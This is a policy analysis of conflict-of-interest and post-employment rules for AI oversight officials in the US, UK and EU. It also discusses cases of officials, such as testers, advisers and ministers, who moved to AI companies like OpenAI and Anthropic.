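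Collin Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic when the Commerce Department chose him to lead the US centre, then called CAISI, in April 2026. His appointment ended after four days. Accounts differ on who ended it, why, and whether he had properly started.

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who say the department chose Burns but then replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still being onboarded. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The story originally said Burns would leave the centre, but Mitchell later removed that line.

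Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove Burns four days into his tenure, a move attributed partly to its antipathy towards Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* says outright that the administration pushed him out over his ties to the company. When Khanna wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August, he said only that "many believe" hostility to Burns's former employer was the reason, and he asked for the specific justification.

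The hostility between the government and Anthropic is well documented. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the government had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

Burns also had a real conflict of interest. He had most recently worked at Anthropic, so the one-year rule would normally have kept him away from its models until some time in 2027 at the latest. But Anthropic had just developed Mythos, perhaps the most important model for the centre to understand that month, so a department could reasonably decide it needed a director who could work on it.

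However, nobody at the department has given that reason on the record. Burns's employment history was already known when the department chose him, and the usual remedies for a former employee are recusal and the sale of shares. The centre also kept Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. His case is only partly comparable, because his job is less powerful and his tie is to a different company.

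The most important fact missing from all four accounts is whether Burns owned shares in Anthropic or OpenAI and, if so, what he had agreed to do with them. Dropping him would have been ordinary conflict control if he had refused to sell a large stake in Anthropic, but that explanation would be much harder to believe if he had already agreed to sell.

On the present evidence, political selection is the more likely explanation. A rule against conflicts should treat recent employees of all frontier labs the same way, but the reported objection was specifically to Anthropic. An administration may legally choose a director it trusts. But if it chooses by former employer, other experts will learn that their chances in government depend on whether the president likes the company they worked for. The people it does hire could also be biased, because they would have a reason to be hard on whichever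 lab was out of favour.

### David Sacks and his waivers

The same administration had been far more tolerant of financial ties a year earlier. David Sacks, co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency at the start of Trump's second term. An adviser in that position can influence the policies that an oversight body works under, though Sacks didn't run one.

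Sacks was an unpaid special government employee, a status meant for temporary experts, and he kept his role at Craft. These employees may work for the government no more than 130 days a year, about half of all working days, according to a letter Senator Warren's office (2025) published that September. Their ethics rules are more flexible for that reason. Section 208 still applies to them, so Sacks needed waivers to work on matters that affected his investments.

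David Sacks received two conflict-of-interest waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. The Lever quotes the cryptocurrency waiver, dated 5 March 2025, in which the White House counsel waived any conflict over "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". The quoted waiver let Sacks work on rules for the whole industry but didn't cover matters about one specific company. *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a newspaper investigation, dates both waivers to March, while *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* dates the AI waiver to June.

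According to the waivers, Sacks had sold or was selling most of his cryptocurrency and AI assets, and the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work. Weiss (2025) reported that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency, including at least $85 million of his own. An NPR report carried by The Public's Radio adds that he sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, and describes ethics waivers as routine paperwork for special government employees.

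A defender could add that stakes in young companies are hard to sell quickly, and that a president who wants an experienced technology investor as an adviser will struggle to find one without investments. If the law required them to sell all their investments, few such people would take a part-time, unpaid job.

The same NPR report found that Sacks and his firm still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis who specialises in government ethics, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous and objective analysis. The Lever reported that Trump had dismissed the director of the Office of Government Ethics a month before the first waiver.

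The figure of 400 is less informative than it sounds, because it includes the firm's investments as well as his own, and by 2025 many technology companies had some tie to AI. The important question is how much Sacks stood to gain from the policies he worked on. The $85 million is the amount of cryptocurrency he sold and doesn't include the value of his remaining AI investments.

Critics on the Senate Banking Committee made a stronger objection in a letter to the Office of Government Ethics. Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public, so nobody outside the government could check the facts the waiver relied on. His remaining interests may have been trivial for him, but the public had to take the word of a lawyer who worked for the president.

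| | Ian Hogarth | David Sacks |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the terms | The science department's permanent secretary | The White House counsel, for the cryptocurrency waiver |
| What he sold | Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Faculty | Most of his cryptocurrency and AI assets, according to the waivers |
| Outside role he kept | General partner at Plural | His role at Craft Ventures |
| Main remedy for what remained | Recusal | Waiver |

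The difference in remedies matters more than the number of investments. Hogarth was supposed to stay out of decisions about companies in which he still had an interest, while Sacks could take part in decisions that affected his remaining interests if they concerned the industry in general. Sacks's case would look better if the White House had published the value of each AI holding he kept, even in broad bands such as $100,000 to $250,000.

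Sacks resigned in March 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*. This critical profile lists him as co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. If he serves as a special government employee, as the council's members usually do, he could qualify for the easier waiver for advisory committees.

Sacks also kept some influence over policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing Sacks's approach inside the White House. Straight Arrow News reported that in July Sacks publicly opposed restrictions on Chinese AI models and called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly". Conflict rules that keep an adviser out of a meeting don't stop his allies from making the same case there.

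## The rules on officials who leave for AI companies

When a tester leaves an oversight body for a frontier lab, her old managers can no longer tell her to recuse herself or move her to another project. Governments rely instead on *post-employment restrictions*, which limit what a former official may do after leaving office, and on rules about job-hunting while she is still there. These rules can restrict:

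- taking the new job, or starting it before a certain date
- contacting former colleagues on the new employer's behalf
- working for the new employer on a matter she handled in government
- using confidential information from the old job
- negotiating for the new job while still in office

A rule against one of these often doesn't prevent the others. For example, a former tester who may not phone her old team can still tell the lab how that team thinks. American law focuses mainly on contacts and job negotiations. British and EU rules let the government delay or forbid the job, but they leave much more to the judgement of the official's old employer.

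### The American bans on contacting the government

The main American law on officials who leave government is section 207 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*. The law makes it a crime for former officials to contact the government on someone else's behalf, with the intent to influence it, in three situations that matter for AI testers.

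| | Permanent ban | Two-year ban | One-year ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | All former executive branch staff | All former executive branch staff | Senior staff only |
| Which matters | Those she worked on personally and substantially, if they involved specific parties | Those pending under her official responsibility in her last year, if they involved specific parties | Any matter on which she wants official action |
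| Whom she may not contact | Any federal agency or court | Any federal agency or court | The agency where she served in her last year |

The permanent ban lasts only as long as the matter it covers, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permanent restriction on any former employee's representations to United States*. If CAISI finishes its work on a model in six weeks and nobody reopens the matter, the ban may have little effect after that.

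A particular matter involving specific parties is something like a contract, a licence or an investigation of a named company. The regulations don't discuss AI, but one of their examples is close to voluntary testing. In that example, a company asks a regulator for advice on a product before applying for approval, and hands over its safety data. The matter already involves a specific party at that stage, so an official who did much of the work on the advice can't later represent the company when it applies. By the same reasoning, a test of an unreleased Google DeepMind model should count, even though no law requires the test.

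It is less clear whether the lab's next model would count as the same matter. Under the regulations, the answer depends on the facts, the parties, the issues, the confidential information and the time that has passed. A contract is almost always a single matter, even after amendments, while a separate later contract is usually a new one. If CAISI tests all of a lab's models under one long agreement, a former tester might be unable to represent the lab on any of them, but if it signs a new agreement for each model, she could probably represent the lab on the next one.

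Within these limits, the ban is strict. A brief phone call to a former colleague about an open case counts as a communication. Attending a meeting in silence can count as an appearance if the former official is there to influence the officials present. She may ask whether CAISSI has finished a test, but she may not ask it to move the test up the queue.

### What a former American official may still do

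Section 207 doesn't stop anyone from taking a job, and it allows most help behind the scenes. In one of the regulations' examples, an official who managed a research contract joins the contractor. At a vice-president's request, she writes a paper on whom to contact at her old agency and what to say. This is allowed as long as she has no direct contact with the government herself. The Department of the Interior gives its staff the same advice. Her help counts as a communication to the agency only if she intends the agency to recognise it as hers.

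The largest gap in the rules for AI is work on general policy. Another example in the regulations concerns an official who drafts a rule for a type of medical device that only three or four companies make or are developing. The rule doesn't involve specific parties because other manufacturers could enter the market later, so the official may leave and represent one of those companies over the final rule or its application in a particular case.

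There are only a few frontier labs, so an official could write the government's testing standard, join a lab and argue with her former colleagues about what the standard requires of it, unless she was senior enough for the one-year ban. Having written the standard doesn't bar her from working on it for the lab, although section 208 would probably have barred her from working on it in office if she had owned the lab's shares.

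She may also lobby members of Congress and their staff, whom the regulations don't count as employees of the United States for this purpose. She can give an agency purely scientific or technological information if she follows a procedure the agency accepts, or if the agency's head publicly certifies that her expertise is outstanding and needed. A former tester could use this exception to show CAISI how a lab's new safeguard works, but probably not to argue that the safeguard is good enough.

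### Who counts as senior

The one-year ban covers officials on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top government posts, and anyone whose basic pay is at least 86.5 per cent of that scale's level II. Level II is $228,000 (Federal Register, 2026), so the threshold for 2026 is $197,220. Basic pay excludes the supplements for expensive cities, and a mid-level tester's basic pay is almost certainly below the threshold.

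The head of the centre could be paid above or below the threshold, since basic pay for career executives in the federal government runs from $151,661 to $228,000 in 2026. A director on $197,000 could lobby NIST about general AI policy the day after leaving, while one on $198,000 would have to wait a year. The officials in Kalmenovitz and colleagues' study gave up pay to stay under this kind of threshold.

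The ban covers contact only with the official's old agency, and *Appendix B to Part 2641* of the Code of Federal Regulations treats NIST as separate from the rest of the Commerce Department. A former senior official of CAISSI, which is part of NIST, may therefore contact the department's Bureau of Industry and Security immediately after leaving. That bureau runs export controls, such as those the government put on Anthropic's models.

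Officials on the Executive Schedule don't benefit from this separation. NIST's director is also the centre's acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). His post is on that schedule, so he would have to avoid the whole Commerce Department for a year after leaving. Cabinet secretaries and the highest-paid White House officials face a two-year restriction, which also covers contact with any official on the Executive Schedule. Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the two White House officials whom Lutnick asked to help manage the centre, are probably in this group.

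The plan to move three of the centre's officials to the White House, which Reuters relayed in October, could also change whom they may contact after leaving government. Section 207 treats an official on loan to another agency ("on detail") as an employee of both agencies. A senior official who left government straight after such a loan couldn't lobby NIST or the White House for a year. But the rule may not apply to the looser arrangement that ABC News described, because it involved no formal loan.

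The Office of Government Ethics can exempt posts from the one-year ban if an agency shows that the ban would cause it undue hardship in recruiting qualified people, and if the exemption creates no potential for undue influence. SEC staff had an exemption until 2013. CAISSI could easily show the hardship, but a former CAISSI director phoning her old deputy on a lab's behalf is a clear case of potential influence. The ethics office's director would decide. Bogardus (2026), in *Trump picks conservative watchdog to head ethics office*, reported that the president's choice for director was Michael Chamberlain, whose group had often raised ethics concerns about Biden's appointees.

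The Justice Department enforces section 207. A wilful breach carries up to five years in prison, and the department can also seek civil penalties. The Office of Government Ethics' yearly survey of conflict-of-interest prosecutions usually includes only a handful of section 207 cases, from a civilian workforce of about two million. The low number may mean that most people obey the law, or that prosecutors rarely hear about informal contact such as a phone call between friends.

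### Job talks, purchases and secrets

Under section 208, an official who is negotiating with a lab may not work on a matter that affects it. The Department of Commerce's *Summary of Ethics Rules on Seeking Employment and Post-Employment Activities* (2020) requires recusal earlier, from the first contact by either side, including a CV or a call from a headhunter who has approached the company. The recusal ends when one side says no, or two months after an unsolicited CV. It also covers matters that affect the company as one member of an industry, so a CAISI tester who sent her CV to five labs might have almost nothing to work on for two months.

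The rule's weakness is that it depends on the tester to apply it. She only has to tell the person who assigned her work about her recusal if it affects a current assignment, but senior staff must notify an ethics official in writing within three days of starting negotiations. The rule also doesn't cover the period before any contact, when an official may only hope for a job, so it would probably have missed much of the favouritism that Tabakovic and Wollmann found among patent examiners.

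Of the American rules, those on government purchases come closest to banning officials from taking a job. An official with a leading role in a purchase above $10 million may not take pay from the contractor for a year. This could affect a Pentagon manager who buys a lab's models, but would hardly affect staff at CAISI, whose entire yearly budget is no more than $10 million and whose testing agreements aren't purchases.

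The Commerce Department also reminds staff that they may never use or disclose protected information after leaving. This may be the most important restriction for AI testers, because they have seen how rival labs' models fail and which tests the government runs. It is also very hard to enforce. When a former tester warns her new colleagues about a certain kind of attack, she may be drawing on ten years of experience or on a competitor's confidential results, and she may not know which.

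Lawyers face stricter rules from their own profession. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* describes a District of Columbia rule that in effect makes law firms screen former government lawyers from matters they handled in office. AI engineers have no professional body that could require a lab to screen former officials in this way.

### Ethics pledges

Several presidents have added to these laws by requiring political appointees to sign an ethics pledge. The Congressional Research Service's *Ethics Pledges and Other Executive Branch Employee Restrictions* lists pledges under Clinton, Obama, Trump and Biden. These pledges can go much further than section 207, but a president can cancel them unilaterally.

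Trump's 2017 pledge banned appointees from lobbying their former agencies for five years. He revoked it in the final hours of his first term, according to a law firm's alert, *President Biden Issues Ethics Executive Order for Appointees* (2021). This freed the people who had signed the pledge, including appointees who left with him that day and would otherwise have been bound for the full five years. Clinton had issued a similar order in his last weeks in office, according to TribLive (2021).

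Biden's ethics pledge addressed one of the gaps in section 207, "shadow lobbying", in which former officials advise lobbyists instead of lobbying in person. The pledge banned this for one year, according to The Hill's *Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions* (2025). Trump revoked the order containing the pledge on the first day of his second term. Headley's *Moving away from his promise, Trump lets “revolving door” restrictions lapse* (2026) found that he had not replaced it by February 2026.

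Trump had promised something stricter in March 2023, when he said he would work to ban officials from taking jobs at "the companies they deal with and that they regulate". Headley rated the promise "Stalled". The ban would have stopped officials from taking the jobs at all, which section 207 does not do. Read literally, though, it might not have applied to staff at CAISI, which does not regulate companies. The earlier pledges would not have covered most of the centre's staff, because only political appointees signed them.

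### Britain after ACOBA

In Britain, a civil servant who leaves AISI may need permission to take her next job, and if so she should not accept or announce it until she has that permission. The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* are meant to address three concerns: the hope of a job may have influenced her work, she may exploit her contacts, or her new employer may gain an unfair advantage from what she knows about government policy or the employer's competitors.

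The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on ministers and the most senior officials until it closed in October 2025. Its functions went to two successors, according to the government's page on *Business Appointment Rules*. The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards now handles former ministers, while the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment to the civil service, handles the most senior officials and special advisers. The Commission's head, Stuart (2025), pointed out in *Advising on exits* that departments themselves handle the vast majority of applications.

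| Grade | How long the rules apply | When she must apply | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretaries and directors general | Two years | For every new job | The prime minister, on the Commission's advice |
| Directors and deputy directors | Two years | If a trigger applies | Her department |
| More junior staff | Usually one year | If a trigger applies | Her department |

The rules have broad triggers, including any official dealings with the new employer in the last two years and access to commercially sensitive information about its competitors. Almost anyone who has tested frontier models at AISI and then moves to a lab would meet at least one of them.

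The department can approve the job, impose a waiting period or attach conditions, such as a ban on lobbying or on working in certain parts of the new employer's business. No condition can last more than two years from her last day of paid service. Unlike section 207, the British rules could stop a former tester from advising a lab in private about government tests. The department should try to find her other work during a waiting period, and if it can't, it may consider paying her.

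Permanent secretaries normally wait at least three months before taking up a new job, and officials at the top two levels normally may not lobby the government for two years. The Commission can tell the prime minister that it considers a job unsuitable. Stuart says that she and three commissioners oversee the Commission's advice on jobs. The Commission publishes the advice once the person takes up the job or the job is announced.

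This independent scrutiny doesn't apply to an ordinary AISI tester. Her application goes to the department that employs AISI's staff, which has reasons to approve it. Ministers want good relations with the labs, and people may be less willing to join AISI if testers have trouble leaving. But her managers know better than an outside panel which models she tested and which secrets she saw.

The rules set no penalty for a former official who ignores a condition. The department must tell the new employer about any conditions, so a lab could hardly claim ignorance, but compliance then depends largely on the fear of embarrassment. Departments publish summaries of their decisions on directors and deputy directors but don't have to do so for more junior staff, so outsiders can't tell how often a department has refused or delayed an AISI tester's move. The Civil Service Commission (2025) told permanent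 secretaries that more information about audits of departments would follow, and those audits could provide that information.

### Article 16 in the European Union

Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations applies to officials who leave the EU AI Office. For two years after leaving, they must tell their institution about any job they intend to take, paid or unpaid. The institution can forbid the job or attach conditions if the job relates to the official's work in her last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests. If a tester moved to a lab she had examined, the job would clearly meet the first requirement and probably the second.

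The institution has 30 working days to answer, and if it doesn't, the move is treated as approved. This protects people from waiting indefinitely, but an overworked personnel office could approve a sensitive move by missing the deadline.

Former senior officials also face an "in principle" 12-month ban on lobbying their old institution's staff about matters they were responsible for in their last three years there. The institution must publish a yearly report on how it applied this rule, with a list of the cases it assessed.

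The same article applies by analogy to temporary and contract staff. This matters for the AI Office, which advertised contract posts for technology specialists when it began hiring in 2024. Many such contracts have a maximum length, so the EU may restrict the next job of someone it could not have kept past that limit.

Article 17 forbids officials from disclosing information from the job without authorisation, even after they leave. Under Article 11a, serving officials must not handle matters in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence, and must inform the institution of such an interest at once. A job offer from a lab would normally count, though the article doesn't define when the duty begins as precisely as the Commerce Department's rule, which applies from first contact.

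The European Commission can forbid officials from taking a particular job when they leave, but it seldom does. In 2022 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, reported on 100 Commission files about staff who were moving to outside jobs or had already left. The Commission had forbidden only two of the moves. The Ombudsman suggested temporarily forbidding more jobs and asking new employers to publish the restrictions on the people they hired. Publishing the restrictions would suit AI well, because a lab's other staff and its competitors would know what the new hire was not supposed to do.

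A case from banking suggests how an institution might handle the departure of an AI body's head. In 2019 Adam Farkas, executive director of the European Banking Authority, asked to leave to run a lobby group for large financial firms. The authority approved the move with conditions. In 2020, after he had started the job, the European Ombudsman concluded that the authority should have forbidden the move. She also criticised it for not cutting off his access to confidential information as soon as he announced his plans. The Ombudsman can criticise an institution but can't overrule it, and the institution has few ways to punish someone who has left, apart from disciplinary measures that may affect their pension.

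### An evaluator who joins the lab she tested

Suppose a mid-level evaluator tests a lab's new model in January 2027. In February, the lab contacts her about a job. She leaves government on 31 March and wants to start at the lab as a safety engineer on 1 July.

If she worked at CAISI, she had to stop all work affecting the lab once it contacted her in February. She can start at the lab on 1 July without anyone's permission, and could have started on 1 April. She may not contact any federal agency on the lab's behalf about the model she tested, for as long as that matter lasts. She may help colleagues prepare for CAISI's next test if she doesn't reveal protected information, and she may attend a NIST meeting to argue about a general standard for frontier models.

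If she worked at AISI, she had to apply before accepting the offer, because she had official dealings with the lab. Her department might approve the job without conditions. If it imposed a six-month waiting period, the six months would count from her last day, so she could start on 1 October, three months later than planned. The department could also let her start on time but bar her from working on the lab's dealings with AISI for a year.

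If she worked at the EU AI Office on a contract, she had to send the Commission a form. If she sent it on her last day, the Commission would have until about mid-May to reply, well before her starting date. It could forbid the job, or allow it on condition that she did no work on the AI Act. If it did not reply by then, she could start.

| | CAISSI | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the government stop her taking the job? | No | Yes, through a waiting period | Yes |
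| Contact with old colleagues about the model she tested | Banned | Depends on her conditions | Depends on her conditions |
| Work on general AI rules for the lab | Allowed | Depends on her conditions | Depends on her conditions |
| Private advice to the lab | Allowed, without protected information | Depends on her conditions | Depends on her conditions |

An official leaving for an AI company could work out most of what the American rules allow before applying for the job. British and European decisions could be much stricter or much looser, depending on who reviews the official's form. A reviewer who wanted to stay in favour with a lab could more easily be lenient under the British and European systems, because approving a job breaks no rule.

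### When the director leaves

The director of the same body would know far more, including the results of every test and the government's plans for the next ones. American law would therefore bar her from more contacts. For two years she could not represent the lab on any specific-party matter that was pending under her in her last year, including tests by staff she never spoke to. If her basic pay was above the threshold, she also could not contact NIST on the lab's behalf about anything for a year. She could still start on 1 July as the lab's head of government relations and advise her new staff on whom to contact.

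If the director of Britain's AISI held the civil service rank of director, two grades below permanent secretary, the department would decide on any application to join an AI company. Officials should consult the secretary of state if the case is especially sensitive, but the Civil Service Commission would advise only if the post were one grade higher. The person who knows most about the labs' unreleased models could therefore join one of those labs without any independent body reviewing the application.

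The European Commission would probably treat the head of the AI Office as a senior official. If she left for an AI company, she could expect a 12-month ban on lobbying Commission staff about her old work, and the Commission would include her case in its yearly report. Farkas's case gives critics a good argument for forbidding such moves altogether.

### Models for AI-specific exit rules

Neither section 207 nor the British rules have a special provision for AI officials. Congress last amended section 207 in 2018, according to the amendment history in another copy of the U.S. Code. The section does have special provisions for other groups. For example, former US trade representatives may never represent or advise a foreign government in its dealings with American agencies. Other agencies have their own exit rules, and legislators could copy some of these for AI.

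The US Patent and Trademark Office, also part of the Commerce Department, already has such a rule. Staff who intend to practise before the office must agree not to represent anyone, or assist in representing anyone, over a patent application they worked on. The ban on assisting covers advice behind the scenes. A similar rule at CAISI would forbid a former tester from helping a lab prepare its arguments about a model she had tested. But she could still take a job at the lab, so she would still have a reason to please a future employer while testing. The patent office had a rule of this kind during the years that Tabakovic and Wollmann studied, and its examiners were still biased.

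Bank supervision offers a stricter model. Under a 2004 law, a federal examiner who had broad, continuing responsibility for a particular bank during at least two of her last 12 months in the job may not take pay from that bank for a year after she leaves. If she does, regulators can have her removed from the bank and bar her from the industry for up to five years. She can work for any other bank in the meantime. Because there are thousands of banks, the ban limits her job options only slightly, but it weakens her reason to be lenient towards the bank she supervises.

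The same rule would be much harsher in AI, because a team that tests every frontier model has examined all of its members' likely employers. A one-year ban on joining a lab they examined could keep them out of frontier AI work for a year. Oversight bodies could avoid this by assigning each tester mainly to one or two labs, but those testers would then spend more time with the same company's staff and have fewer models to compare.

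Britain could tighten its rules on officials who leave for AI companies without a new law. The rules normally cover junior officials for one year after they leave, but departments can already extend this to two years for particular roles in exceptional cases. AISI's evaluators have a good claim to be an exceptional case, because they see several competitors' unreleased models and their grades, though below director, are a poor guide to how much they know. The longer period would matter most for someone who left AISI for a university and joined a lab 18 months later, after the usual one-year period had ended.

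## Where AI officials have gone after leaving government

Nobody keeps a public register of where AI officials go when they leave government. Researchers rely on press releases, online CVs and news reports, so they are more likely to miss an engineer who changes jobs quietly than a cabinet member who joins OpenAI. Two groups tried to count departures in 2026, and their results appear to conflict.

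### Two ways to count

In October 2026, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, which covers 27 former chief AI officers of federal agencies. It found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had.

How agencies filled the job probably explains much of this. President Biden told agencies in 2023 to appoint chief AI officers, and FedScoop reported that 89 per cent of those publicly announced held another post at the same time. Almost all were internal appointments. A chief information officer who adds AI to her duties for a year is still mainly a chief information officer, and her next employer will probably hire her as one.

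The finding doesn't show that these officials stayed out of industry, because an official who came from a technology company can continue their career by returning to one. Gregory Barbaccia, for example, was the federal chief information officer and led the council of chief AI officers. In July, Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley (2026) reported in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* that he was going back to Palantir, a data company with large government contracts.

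Chief AI officers also have no authority over frontier labs. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, they coordinate their own agency's use of AI, promote innovation and manage the risks of that use. A tester at CAISSI has rarer skills than they do, so her next job could be very different from theirs.

*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, starts from the companies instead. The group searched for senior Biden administration officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. It judged seniority by job title and scope of work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. By 3 August 2026, it had found 98 people.

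Nine days later the total was over 100, according to the group's newsletter, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). OpenAI had hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14, Meta 9 and Palantir 3. More than half had gone elsewhere. The group also counts people hired by chipmakers, lobby groups, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that prominently invest in AI start-ups, which means many people on its list don't work for a frontier lab.

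The group wants a future Democratic administration to keep these people out of senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement. It accepts that the Trump administration may have pushed some career officials out of government, but argues they could have found work outside AI. It also separately tracks people who shape Trump's AI policy, so Democrats aren't its only target. Readers should know that the group collected the names to support its demand, though this doesn't make the counts wrong.

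Brookings started with people who had held an office, so its approach can show what share of them went into industry. The tracker can't, because it leaves out everyone who went elsewhere, such as Elham Tabassi, who left NIST for Brookings. A president makes roughly 4,000 political appointments, so the tracker's hundred people could be as little as 2 or 3 per cent of Biden's, though it also includes some career officials and probably misses others. The tracker is better at showing which companies hire from government, because the Brookings sample of 27 people is too small for that.

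Neither count separates out the people who tested frontier models. The newsletter names 13 officials who joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Palantir, but does not describe any of them as testers. Most had worked in defence, diplomacy or national security, and two came from the Commerce Department office that funded new chip factories. Individual cases are more useful for learning where testers went.

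| Person | Government post | Power over AI companies | Gap before the new job | New role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AI Safety Institute | Tested models by agreement | A few months | Anthropic, "beneficial deployments" |
| Paul Christiano | Senior technical adviser, US centre | Helped to evaluate models | None, as he kept his post | Board of the OpenAI Foundation |
| Dean Ball | Senior AI adviser, White House science office | Helped to write policy | Almost a year | OpenAI, head of Strategic Futures |
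| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister | Could propose laws; set up AISI | 15 months | Part-time adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft |
| Dan Driscoll | US Army Secretary | Influenced what the Army bought | Two months | OpenAI, senior counsellor |
| Paul Nakasone | Director, National Security Agency | No formal power at the time | Four months | Board of OpenAI |

### Officials who tested models

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and had joined Anthropic by the middle of that year. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* names her as one of several former Biden officials at the company. Her job concerns uses of AI in fields such as health and education, so it depends less on government contacts than a lobbying job would.

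Kelly's institute signed a testing agreement with Anthropic in August 2024. That November, less than three months before she left, it published a joint test with the UK's AISI of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers reported that they could get round the model's safeguards in most cases, a finding that a director who wanted to please the company would be unlikely to publish. But AISI would have known if she had watered it down, so the report doesn't show what she would have done alone. She also left just after a change of president, when many political appointees need a new job.

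Paul Christiano's case is more unusual because he joined a lab's board without leaving government. He had led alignment research at OpenAI before evaluating frontier models at the US centre and its predecessor. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that he would join its board and its Safety and Security Committee, and attend the company's board as a non-voting observer. The announcement still described him as a senior adviser at the centre.

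The announcement included the condition that Christiano recuse himself at the centre from all OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. Barring him from all evaluations is sensible, since a harsh report on a Google model could help OpenAI, but it also means that one of the government's most experienced evaluators can no longer evaluate models. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether the recusal covers general testing standards, which aren't evaluations but would affect OpenAI along with every other lab.

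Recusal also can't remove what Christiano already knows about other labs' models, and he now helps to oversee safety at one of their competitors.

The announcement doesn't say when he began talks with OpenAI. That date matters more than the day he joined, because federal rules require officials to recuse themselves as soon as contact about a job begins. The centre handled the conflict properly if he stopped working on OpenAI's models when the talks began, but his recusal came too late if he evaluated one during the talks.

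There is little sign that joining OpenAI's board has made Christiano less critical of the industry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. In November he said of the labs' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. But he could criticise the whole industry and still be gentler on OpenAI than on its rivals.

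OpenAI also had its own reason to want a well-known critic. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, says that an agreement with California's attorney general required the foundation to add a director who was not also on the company's board. Christiano's appointment met this requirement about six weeks before the deadline, and the website says the timing looks like public relations. If so, OpenAI wanted his reputation for independence, and leniency in government would have made him less valuable. That would fit Che's theory, in which officials gain from being strict, better than the idea that the job was a reward for favours.

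### Officials who made policy

Dean Ball, an adviser in the White House science office, was a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which gave CAISI a part in evaluating frontier models for national security risks. He never tested or regulated a lab himself, and he left government in August 2025. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* that he would join OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead a new team on the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs, and relations between labs, governments and society.

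Ball had argued for private governance of AI before he entered government, so it is more likely that OpenAI hired him because it liked his views than that he adopted them to get hired. The plan's light touch on regulation also suited OpenAI's competitors as well as OpenAI, which weakens the case for reading it as a favour to a future employer.

Rishi Sunak had the most power of anyone in the table, because as prime minister he could have proposed laws to bind the labs. He chose voluntary testing and said Britain would not rush to regulate. He lost office in July 2024 and in October 2025 became an adviser to Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, and to Microsoft. ACOBA's published conditions barred him from lobbying the British government for either company until July 2026, two years after he left office. They also barred him from advising either company on British government contracts or using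 privileged information. He said he would give his pay to charity and would not advise on British policy.

Another former British minister, George Osborne, joined OpenAI in December 2025 to run its programme for national governments. He had left the Treasury in 2016, years before OpenAI sold any products. His contacts may well help the company, but he almost certainly did not make decisions as chancellor with a job there in mind.

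Tarun Chhabra held the same kind of post, coordinating technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, before he joined Anthropic. Such hires don't always give a company influence with the administration in power. Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic's recruitment of former Biden staff had aggravated people working on AI in the Trump administration. The Revolving Door Project worries that the next Democratic president might bring the same people back into government. In that case, the rules for officials who arrive from industry would matter more than the rules for those who leave government.

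### Officials who bought technology or used it

Dan Driscoll resigned as Army Secretary at the start of September 2026, and OpenAI announced on 2 November that it had created a post for him. He will advise on how AI can strengthen national security, with a focus on American allies. *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that Driscoll had pushed the military to buy commercial software instead of having its own built. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that OpenAI was hiring significant officials to strengthen its relationship and business with the government.

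Driscoll's push for commercial software could benefit OpenAI, but it could also benefit dozens of other suppliers and save the Army money. He reportedly left after clashes with the Defense Secretary, so he may not have planned the move for long. The ban on contacting his old department probably applies to him for a year, but it wouldn't stop him from approaching allied governments, which much of his new work involves.

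A more technical official, Alexis Bonnell, had made the same move in April 2025. She left the Air Force Research Laboratory, where she was the first chief information officer, for OpenAI, according to DefenseScoop's *Former AFRL CIO, director of digital capabilities joins OpenAI* (2025). Officials like her can affect which company wins a contract, but they have no say in whether a model is safe enough to release.

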